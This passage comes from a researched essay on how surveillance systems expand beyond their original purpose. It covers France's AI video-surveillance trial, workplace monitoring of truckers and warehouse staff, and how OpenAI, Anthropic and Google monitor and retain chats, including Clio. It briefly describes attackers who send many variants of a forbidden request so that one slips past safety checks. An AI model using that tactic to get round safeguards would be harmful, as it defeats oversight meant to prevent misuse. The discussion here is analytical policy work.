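| People or vehicles in forbidden areas, or going the wrong way | Satisfactory overall |
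| Dense crowds | Satisfactory overall |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects and firearms | Uneven |
| Fires and people who have fallen | Very unsatisfactory |

Even the good results call for some caution. SNCF reported 100 per cent precision for dense crowds during the Games, but this was based on only five alerts, all correct. Operators often set the software to react only to extreme events so that false alarms would not overwhelm their staff. RATP received no crowd-movement alerts during the Games and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. Operators rarely measured what the software missed, because that would have required someone to watch all the footage.

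The software often made basic mistakes. It mistook benches, cleaning equipment and seated homeless people for abandoned objects. At one Olympic site, branches moving in the wind set off intrusion alerts. Before the operational phase, the Paris police gave up on detecting falls because the software confused people with any object of similar size.

The committee concluded that the system had limited but real operational value, though it had led to very few interventions. It did not find that the trial, as run, violated civil liberties. The committee considered it a political choice whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

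Parliament has chosen to extend it each time:

| Date | Decision | Trial runs until | Where the software may be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Law on the 2024 Olympics | March 2025 | Sports, recreational and cultural events |
| April 2025 | Constitutional Council rejects an extension | Already expired | None |
| February 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Olympics | December 2027 | The same events |
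| July 2026 | Law on everyday security, known as RIPOST | 2030 | Also public buildings and places at particular risk |

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, rejected the 2025 extension on procedural grounds. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group, notes that the extension was an amendment to a transport security bill and had no direct or indirect link to the original text. The Sénat's final text of the Winter Olympics law then revived the trial, let more municipal staff see the alerts under police supervision, and required operators' training to cover civil liberties.

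Five months later the RIPOST law went further. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government said that the aims would stay exactly the same, but that the software could also cover political events, such as an international summit, and places listed by the interior minister, such as tourist sites. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says that each authorisation for a listed place can last three months and that officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August.

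A review by the Sénat found the French trial's results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and leaned towards prolonging the trial. The government then argued that it would learn more by using the system more often and in more varied ways. In Volokh's account of learning, a successful first trial makes people confident enough to go further, while a total failure puts them off. The French trial did neither, and, oddly, its inconclusive results became an argument for a bigger one. Swedish legislators reasoned similarly when they blamed a power's disappointing results on the limits placed on it.

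There was some justification for extending the trial. The Games were a poor test because so many police were on the streets that an automatic alert added little, and the operators who used the software wanted to keep it. But if failure and success both lead to an extension, the results have little bearing on the decision. A better law would have set in advance how many correct alerts the software had to produce, and which of the eight tasks Parliament would drop if it fell short. Fire and fall detection would have been obvious ones to drop.

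Low cost explains only part of the French case. The cameras were already there, but each one needed careful calibration for its angle, lighting and usual crowds, and somebody had to be free to respond to alerts, so m, as used above, was fairly high. Political commitment and two Olympic Games probably mattered as much.

The trial is still limited to preventing terrorism and serious harm to people, and an attempt to add shoplifting failed. The Assemblée nationale had passed a separate bill at first reading to let shops use such software against theft until the end of 2027. A deputy tried to add its contents to the RIPOST law, but the joint committee of both chambers removed them. La Quadrature du Net says that many shops use the software anyway, although the Conseil d'État and the data protection authority consider it illegal.

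### Detectors that take written instructions

The French software could detect only what its makers had trained it to detect. A program that spots intruders can't spot fires until somebody retrains it on labelled images of fires. Text classifiers used to have the same limitation. A company that wanted to find threats had to gather thousands of labelled examples, and if it later wanted to find drug sales, it had to gather a new set and train again.

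Large language models remove most of that work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run, takes a written policy and the content to check, reasons about whether the content violates the policy, and returns a decision. An employee can therefore change what the model looks for by editing the policy instead of retraining the model.

Suppose a company instructs a model, through a written policy, to flag messages that threaten violence against a person. Someone then adds "or that encourage employees to stop work" to the policy. The same model, with the same access to the company's messages, now looks for strikes as well as threats. With earlier systems, this change would have needed a budget, a data set and several weeks of an engineer's time, and any of these might have led a colleague to ask what it was for.

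OpenAI presents this flexibility as an advantage, and for many purposes it is. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces ready-made policies on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Developers can adapt them or "extend them to cover additional risk areas". A small company can protect teenagers without building its own classifier, and can fix a badly worded rule within hours.

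The policies also work for "offline analysis", which means checking content that users have already posted. If the company has kept two years of messages, it can use the edited policy to search all of them for talk of strikes, including messages written when the detector flagged only threats. AI companies that store conversations to prevent misuse can do the same.

Writing a good policy is still difficult. OpenAI says even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, and the resulting policies can leave gaps or block too much. Someone also has to test an edited policy on examples with known answers, because a sentence that seems clear may work badly on slang, jokes or fiction. Running a large model on every message takes more computing power than running a small classifier, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

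Human review may cost the most. A service might carry ten million messages a day, of which 100 contain real threats (these figures are invented too). A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking the flagged messages takes about 840 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. If the new rule about strikes makes mistakes at the same rate, the company needs another 100 reviewers.

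Adding a new target to an existing surveillance system is cheap, but handling it properly is expensive. A company can avoid the expense by acting on the model's decisions without checking them, but then the people it wrongly flags suffer for the errors. Rules that require testing and human review before anyone acts on a flag would make the company pay for those checks and think harder about whether it needs the new use.

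Volokh also suggests deliberately making the later use expensive, for instance by buying cameras that cannot work with face-recognition software. That is difficult with a model designed to follow whatever policy it receives. Safeguards would have to control changes to the policy instead, through rules on who may edit it, a permanent record of each version, and approval from someone outside the team that wants the change.

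## How workplace safety data becomes performance data

Employers often start monitoring for a good reason. A tired truck driver can kill people, and an attacker with a stolen password can shut down a hospital. The device or software that guards against these dangers usually has to run all the time, so it produces a continuous record of the working day. Managers can then use the record to rank workers, discipline them or decide whose job to cut. As with cameras and web filters, using the system this way costs much less than setting it up for safety.

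Suppose a warehouse gives its trained forklift drivers cards that start the trucks, so that nobody untrained can drive one. The system logs who started each truck and when. A year later, a supervisor notices that the log also shows who is slow to return from lunch, and starts bringing it to annual reviews. The warehouse collects no new data, but it now uses a safety log to judge how hard people work.

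### Why consent is weak at work

Drivers can rarely refuse the log, because refusing may mean losing their jobs. European data protection authorities therefore say that employers generally cannot rely on consent. Employers usually claim a legitimate interest instead, which they must weigh against the workers' rights. US employers can mostly monitor their own equipment without doing this, although a few states, including New York, require them to give notice.

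Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit by Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. She says the company fired her after she objected to AI software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus. These are only allegations so far.

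Workers may not know where their data goes. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) cites an investigation by three US universities, which found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

### Electronic logs in American trucks

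US rules have limited truckers' working hours since the 1930s, but drivers could easily falsify a paper logbook. In 2012 Congress told the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices, and the requirement took effect in December 2017. The device connects to the truck's engine and records when the engine runs, how far the truck travels and roughly where it is, at least once an hour while the truck is moving. The driver logs in and marks time as driving, other work or rest.

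The rule requiring logging devices in trucks was meant to prevent fatigue by enforcing limits on drivers' hours. It does not require companies to track trucks in real time or record how hard drivers brake. But Karen Levy, in *Labor Under Many Eyes*, explains that the logging device is often one module of a "fleet management system" that does both. She compares the rule to an order that everyone buy a phone that makes calls. Nearly every phone on sale also has a camera and GPS, so in practice people would have to buy a smartphone.

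Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, spent about ten years studying long-haul trucking. In *Data Driven*, Levy describes companies that track braking, fuel use and unsignalled lane changes, and use the results to make scorecards comparing drivers with their colleagues. Insurers and firms that sell drivers overnight parking also want the data. A dispatcher hundreds of miles away can now dispute a driver's account of traffic or fatigue. Some companies have also run bonus schemes that involve drivers' families. In *ELDs Enhance Productivity, Driver Satisfaction*, Park (2020) calls the logging data "pure gold for fleet managers", who can use it to plan trips better.

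The law restricts the government's use of data from electronic logging devices (ELDs) much more tightly than the employer's. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, enforcement staff may use the logs only to check compliance with the rules on hours. During a court challenge to the devices in 2016, an appeals judge asked whether the government might start using the data for other purposes. The Transportation Department's lawyer answered that an official policy of December 2015 expressly limited its use to hours, according to Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?*

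The only limit on how employers use this data is a ban on harassment, which also covers connected fleet systems, according to *ELD Rule Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) from FMCSA, the federal truck-safety regulator. The definition is narrow, covering only uses of the data that a company knows, or should know, will make a driver break the rules on hours or drive while ill or exhausted. Overdrive recounts a case from Levy's book in which a dispatcher messaged an apparently sleeping driver as often as once a minute, asking why he was not back at work. Under this definition, the messages could be harassment if they cut short a required rest, but not if the driver had already rested long enough and was fit to drive.

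The same regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Harassment of drivers prohibited* (2015), lets companies use the technology to monitor productivity as long as they do not harass anyone. Before monitoring devices were compulsory, federal law stated that they "may be used to monitor productivity of the operators", according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Electronic logging devices and brake maintenance regulations* (2017). Congress deleted that sentence in 2012, when it made the devices compulsory, and the regulator then put a similar one in its own rule.

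Like the Patriot Act's secret searches in drug cases, performance monitoring therefore broke no limit in the law. But the mandate spread the equipment to companies that might otherwise never have bought it. Levy says regulators knew that many firms would buy the fuller systems and based some of their cost and benefit estimates on them. They also discussed keeping the legally required data separate from the rest, but this never happened.

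### The mandate and road crashes

In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that federally mandated truck monitoring devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether the devices had made trucking safer. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier served as a control group, so if the mandate worked, small carriers should have improved relative to them.

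After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer violations of the limits on hours. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent. Small carriers' crashes did not fall compared with those of large carriers, and may have increased.

The three researchers also published simpler before-and-after figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which compare roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018.

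| Type of carrier | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Up by about as much |
| Large fleets | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, but not significantly |

Their explanation is that most of these drivers earn more if they cover more miles, so once they could no longer stretch the day by falsifying a logbook, they drove faster. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people who can no longer safely break one rule break another instead. Here the second offence may be worse, because research has linked fatal truck crashes much more closely to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

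The study is limited because it covers less than nine months after the mandate and because small carriers differ from large ones in many ways. The researchers did adjust for the number of inspections and the volume of freight. Earlier work had found fewer crashes at carriers with more of the devices, but careful companies may have been quicker to buy them. Levy goes further than the study in saying that surveillance in trucking fails as a safety technology. She adds that experienced drivers, who tend to be the safest, are often the ones who quit rather than accept monitoring.

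The study is also weak evidence about monitoring by managers. The strongest effects were among owner-operators, who typically have no manager to send them a scorecard. The study tested stricter enforcement of the limits on hours, so a fleet that coaches its drivers about speeding might get a different result.

### Cameras that face the driver

Many fleets now add a camera that films the driver. Software looks for drooping eyelids, a nodding head or a phone in the hand, and sounds an alarm. Companies also sell wearable devices that check a driver's heartbeat or brain waves. Most camera systems also save a clip and send it to the company, although an alarm can wake a driver without any record being kept.

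A trial suggests that coaching truck drivers with video clips can reduce risky driving. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech put event-triggered cameras in trucks at two carriers for 17 weeks. For the first four weeks, managers could not see the recordings. After managers began to coach drivers with them, the rate of safety-related events, such as hard braking and swerving, fell by 37 per cent at one carrier and 52 per cent at the other. The trial had no control group and counted risky events rather than crashes, but the drops were large. The benefit seems to have come from managers judging how people drove, which makes it harder to separate safety data from performance data.

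A false fatigue alarm annoys a driver for a few seconds, but an error does more harm when it goes on a scorecard that can reduce the driver's pay. In 2021 Amazon began installing AI cameras in its US delivery vans, saying that crashes had fallen by 48 per cent in a pilot. Vice reported that the drivers, who work for contractors, had to sign a biometric consent form or lose their jobs. Some later told Vice that their scores dropped when the cameras recorded another car cutting them off, and that lower scores cost them bonuses.

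There seems to be no official count of vehicles with such cameras. In a 2023 survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, drivers who had the cameras rated them just over two out of ten.

### From office security to activity scores

Office employers log door badges, logins and file transfers to catch intruders and prevent leaks. The same logs also show when people arrive and how long their computers sit idle. In 2023, Google told staff that it would use badge data to track attendance and that repeated absence from the office could count in their performance reviews.

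In December 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000. The company had filmed its staff continuously, with sound, and justified this as protection against theft. It had also installed software on some computers that took regular screenshots and counted periods of three to 15 minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity. The company could deduct this inactivity from employees' pay if they did not make up the time.

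Estimates of how common such tools are vary widely because surveys measure different things. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, published in 2025, found that 90 per cent of US firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 40 per cent of Japanese firms. Those figures include programs that only assign shifts. In a 2023 poll for Britain's data protection regulator, 19 per cent of people believed that an employer had monitored them. Neither survey shows how many employers used data from a security system to score staff.

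Activity is often a poor measure of work. Bussewitz describes Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist who treated patients with chronic diseases and often needed interpreters to talk to them. Her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Office workers can also fake activity. In 2024, the bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees over claims that they had simulated keyboard use.

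Newer systems mix helpful functions with scoring from the start. Burger King's AI chatbot, Patty, speaks to staff through a headset. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that it warns them when a soda fountain runs low and tracks whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you.

### What European courts ask

The main European case on office monitoring is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. It banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for just over a week and then confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée, some about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him.

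The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to six that Romania had failed to protect Bogdan Bărbulescu's privacy. Bărbulescu knew that his employer banned personal use of work computers, but the Romanian judges had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages. They had also accepted that monitoring could protect the company's computer systems and trade secrets. The European judges called these reasons theoretical, because nobody had suggested that he had put either at risk.

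The ruling lists six questions for national courts. Suppose a European haulage company installs cameras that sound an alarm when a driver's eyes close, and two years later uses stored recordings to choose which drivers to lay off.

| Question from *Bărbulescu* | The alarm | The layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice in advance? | Yes, if it explained the cameras | No, unless it announced this use too |
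| How far does the monitoring intrude? | Less far, if it keeps no footage | Further, because it needs a long record |
| Does the employer have a legitimate reason? | Preventing crashes | Choosing whom to keep |
| Would something less intrusive work? | Perhaps, such as shorter shifts | Probably, such as existing crash records |
| What are the consequences, and do they serve the stated aim? | A warning sound | Loss of a job, for a different aim |
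| Are there adequate safeguards? | Deleting footage quickly would help | Drivers would need a way to dispute errors |

The alarm would probably pass and the layoffs would probably fail, mainly because of the first and fifth questions. The fifth, whether the employer used the results for its declared aim, is close to purpose limitation. But the questions are factors to weigh, so an employer can do badly on one and still win.

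In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras to investigate theft, by 14 votes to three. A manager near Barcelona had found monthly losses that grew to about €25,000. He installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. Ten days of footage showed employees helping to steal goods, and the company dismissed 14 people. The court said a slight suspicion would not justify secret filming, but the manager reasonably suspected serious theft by several people acting together. The tills were open to the public, the filming was short, and the company used the footage only to find the thieves. A supermarket that kept filming to identify slow cashiers could not rely on this ruling.

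### Amazon's scanners in France

Unlike those two cases, the one in CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) involved permanent measurement of a whole workforce. Amazon's French warehouse company gives each worker a scanner to record the items they store, pick and pack. Amazon used the data to manage stock and orders, and also to plan shifts, train workers and appraise them every week. CNIL fined the company €32 million in December 2023.

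The CNIL did not dispute that Amazon needed detailed data to keep its warehouses safe and its service reliable, but it objected to three indicators. One flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that haste causes errors. The other two recorded gaps between scans, one for gaps of one to ten minutes and the other for gaps of ten minutes or more. The regulator said the indicators could together force workers to account for every pause, and concluded that Amazon's legitimate interest did not justify them. It also found no need to keep every detail about every worker for 31 days, since weekly totals would be enough for appraisals.

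Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court ruled all three indicators lawful in December 2025. It reasoned that the first indicator is meant to find storage errors and does not make anyone work at a certain speed. The idle-time indicator ignores shorter pauses, and the court understood the third to cover only the minutes around scheduled breaks.

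The court upheld the finding on storage. According to the summary in ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), Amazon had kept all the indicators for 31 days for several purposes and could not show that each purpose required it. The court reduced the fine to €15 million, which also covered faults Amazon had not contested, such as poor security for its video system.

The ruling lets an employer measure workers almost to the second if it can tie the measurement to a practical need, but the employer must prove how long it needs the data for each purpose. That requirement could restrain performance scoring, because correcting a misplaced item takes only that day's data, while comparing workers over a season takes months of it. But the ruling would still allow a weekly score, which may be enough to put workers under pressure.

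### Recording staff to train AI agents

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally take snapshots of their screens. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the aim was to train AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use menus and shortcuts. Employees could not opt out at first, according to Mahoning Matters' *Mark Zuckerberg sends shocking message to Meta employees*.

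Meta did not present this as a safety measure, but it does show that detailed records of office work have become valuable for training AI in the past few years. A company that already captures screens to catch data thieves holds much the same material and could be tempted to train on it.

Meta promised not to use its employee tracking data for performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. The promise addresses the usual fear about monitoring, but not the larger one that an employee could be reviewed fairly and still lose her job to a system trained on how she did it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

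More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that by June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Many skilled engineers acted together to win this small concession, and most warehouse workers have less bargaining power than they do.

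Employers have also begun to judge people on how much they use AI. In April 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told staff that performance reviews would include questions about their AI use. Soon afterwards, a Microsoft executive told managers to consider AI use when assessing people. Companies already keep logs of AI tools for security and billing, so counting each person's requests takes little extra work. Like a keystroke count, this would be a poor measure of how well someone works.

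### New laws on monitoring at work

*AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) reports that US state legislatures are trying to respond. Most of the rules so far concern decisions about workers rather than the collection of their data. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about discipline or dismissal. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to give notice before software takes over decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal. A stronger California bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was too broad.

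EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law a directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app. The directive forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting any data about them when they are not working. For other employees, the AI Act treats software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, but the EU has delayed the rules for such software.

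One part of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue does not count as an emotion under the act, so cameras that detect drooping eyelids remain legal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. An employer could therefore use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not to infer from his face that he is unhappy at work.

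## What AI companies record to prevent misuse, and who else can use it

People tell chatbots things they might hide from an employer, such as a diagnosis or a plan to resign. AI companies check these conversations for misuse, which produces flags, scores and reviewers' decisions, including some about people who did nothing wrong. The checks also give the companies a reason to keep chats that users thought they had deleted.

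### One chat under review

If a crime novelist asks ChatGPT how a character might learn a judge's daily routine, her chat can go through the checks described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026).

Automated systems first examine what a user writes and the account's activity. OpenAI uses classifiers to flag likely violations and reasoning models that can assess a message more carefully. Hash matching compares uploads with known illegal images, and blocklists catch material already listed. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the classifiers work on text, images and audio in real time.

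If a system flags the chat, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the novelist's earlier use. OpenAI says it does this because software may miss intent or nuance. A reviewer who saw only her question about the judge might suspect she was a stalker. Seeing three chapters of her novel as well would remove that suspicion, so protecting her from a false accusation requires reading more of what she wrote.

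The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or send the case for a deeper investigation, which can end in a report to the police. A banned user loses the account and any others OpenAI links to them, and the company tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI's description has no figures for how many chats its systems flag or how many flags reviewers dismiss, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff read innocent conversations.

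Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, works in a similar way. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on one of the company's analysis tools, describes how classifiers flag chats, which a small group of staff may then read. The paper also reports that the classifiers often flagged harmless material, including job applications, programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

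Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers read some chats to improve the company's services and others to enforce its rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Users can stop the reviews for improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but Google may still have people review their chats to protect itself, its users and the public. This safety exception resembles those in the laws described earlier.

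Google has broadened the wording of that exception. In March 2025, it told users that when the setting was off, it kept their chats for up to 72 hours to provide the service and process feedback (Google, 2025). The 2026 notice keeps the 72 hours but adds protecting Google, its users and the public as a purpose. Google may only be describing something it already did, and its example, having the chats available after a system failure, is harmless.

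For European users, Google justifies safety monitoring by its legitimate interests, which it says include fighting fraud and abuse as well as research that improves its services and benefits the public. A European who argued that research goes beyond the safety purpose would therefore be objecting to a use Google had already listed.

### How long the records last

The table compares the companies' current rules, taken mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice. The last row comes from their rules for business customers.

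| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety | No separate consumer period stated | 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed chat | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it |
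| Safety scores | No separate period stated for ChatGPT | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | No separate period stated |
| Business accounts with minimal storage | No prompts or answers, with exceptions | No prompts or answers, except with the most capable models | 72 hours with history off |

Anthropic's safety scores can last the longest. If its software flags the novelist's chat, the company may keep the text for two years and the score for seven, whether or not a person agreed with the flag. The company could then hold the score for five years without the text that would show it was a mistake.

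On paper, Anthropic's retention rules have become slightly narrower. The company already had the two-year and seven-year limits in 2024, but its policy then covered safety scores for all products and did not require, as it does now, that the chat had been flagged. It has also cut how long it stores feedback from ten years to five.

A bigger change came in 2025, when Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train models on their chats. Before then, it did not train on those chats by default. If users agree, Anthropic may store their chats for up to five years. Its stated aims include making Claude safer and better at reasoning. Users can refuse, and chats they delete will not be used in future training, but Anthropic cannot remove them from models it has already trained.

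### Customers who were promised no storage

AI companies offer zero data retention to businesses that handle data they cannot easily leave with another company, such as medical records or legal advice. Under this arrangement, the AI company discards each prompt and answer after processing it. Safety software can still check each exchange as it happens, but it cannot compare it with earlier ones.

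On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made an exception to zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention. The company argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Software that doesn't keep earlier versions cannot detect the repetition. Spying and extortion campaigns may also be spread over many sessions.

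This extended monitoring to customers who had barely been monitored before, and from single exchanges to a month of activity. Anthropic added safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored chats. Only a few approved reviewers can open them, for instance after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Many customers still found the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Less than three months later, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. It sends its findings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Eligible customers got zero retention back for two of the models while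 they waited.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. Its staff told Axios that risks often appear only across interactions over time (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which automated systems compare related interactions, and OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but not what anyone wrote. OpenAI can act on this information, and a customer who disagrees can choose to share the content in an appeal.

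Both companies still monitor more deeply than they did under the old form of zero retention, but with much stronger safeguards than Anthropic's June rule had. The argument for looking across sessions is sound, although Anthropic does not say in its announcement how many attacks the stored data exposed. Alerting the customer makes sense if a thief is using a bank's password, but it would do little if the customer itself were planning an attack, so it matters a lot which customers qualify.

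The new design also gives employers another safety record about their staff. If a bank analyst's chats trigger an alert, the bank receives it. Anthropic describes nothing that would stop a manager from raising the alert at the analyst's annual review, so any limits would have to come from employment law or the bank's own rules.

OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store chats that its classifiers flag and have people read them. It also keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

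Consumers such as the novelist have no comparable way to hold their own logs, only a settings page. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers on its design, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important.

### Clio, from misuse to the economy

The checks described so far judge whether a chat breaks a rule. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues describe five steps:

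1. A Claude model reads each chat and notes facts about it, such as the language and a short summary of the request. The novelist's might be "help with the plot of a crime novel".
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of a set number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
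3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
4. A model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with crime plots perhaps under creative writing.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map or a tree, and can see, for example, which groups are growing.

A run over 100,000 chats would cost an estimated $48.81, so asking a new question about how people use Claude is inexpensive.

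Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that writes the summaries has instructions to leave out private details. The system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the groups has the same privacy instructions, and another model then removes any description that still contains private information.

Anthropic tested Clio's privacy layers on 5,000 conversations, which a model graded from one (identifies a person) to five (identifies nobody). About 10 per cent of the original chats scored one or two. After the chats were summarised, this fell to about 1.5 per cent, and no final group description scored below four. The grading model was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. These are good results, but one model was checking the work of another, and Anthropic acknowledges that several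 layers could fail together. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) has since shown, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats, that private details can leak through all of the layers.

The safety version of Clio leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic designed it this way because it cannot ban users without identifying their accounts. The company used it to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, and people reselling access to Claude. People investigate a group that Clio has found before the company acts on it.

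Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about American politics, voting and democratic participation, Clio grouped them, and staff looked more closely at the suspicious groups. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. To find it, the company also had to sort through the conversations of people who were only trying to understand how voting works.

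The research version has spread furthest. Anthropic used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, partly to look for early signs of how AI will affect knowledge work. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups design studies with it. Stanford researchers studied how people divide work with AI, an Oxford group studied how people feel while using it, and METR, which evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers.

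The outsiders saw only categories and percentages, not the chats themselves. According to Anthropic, each study used about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts and none from business customers. The Claude Code sample came only from people who had agreed to let the company use their data for improvement. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the results.

As with FISA, whether this counts as widening depends on which purpose it is compared with. The 2024 paper presented research and safety as joint purposes from the start, so using Clio to study the economy stayed within its stated purposes. Compared with the novelist's reason for typing her question, though, research and safety are both new uses. European law is fairly lenient about this, because the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards.

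The monitoring has clearly expanded from misuse and general patterns of use to people's jobs and moods, and its audience has grown from Anthropic's staff to outside researchers and the public. The expansion is modest and reveals hardly anything more about any one person, because the published results describe groups. The safeguards are stronger than in the version used for safety, and Anthropic announced each step. Much of what the outside groups learned would be hard to find out in any other way.

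When a research study finds a category of people breaking the rules, Anthropic's standard practice is to give the aggregated data to its safety team, which enforces those rules. The data contain no names, but the team has a version of Clio that can identify people. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* discloses both versions on one page, but mentions the safety version only in the last paragraph.

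### Age and identity checks

Companies also collect new data to decide who may use which features. OpenAI estimates whether each ChatGPT user is under 18 and gives those it considers minors a version with less graphic content and no romantic or violent role play. It bases the estimate on factors such as how long the account has existed and when the person is usually online. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as a minor.

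This caution protects teenagers, but adults bear the consequences of its errors. If the system misjudged one in 50 of 500 million adults (both figures are invented), ten million people would have to accept the restricted version or prove their age. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-verification company, to check ages, and users can submit a selfie or an identity document.

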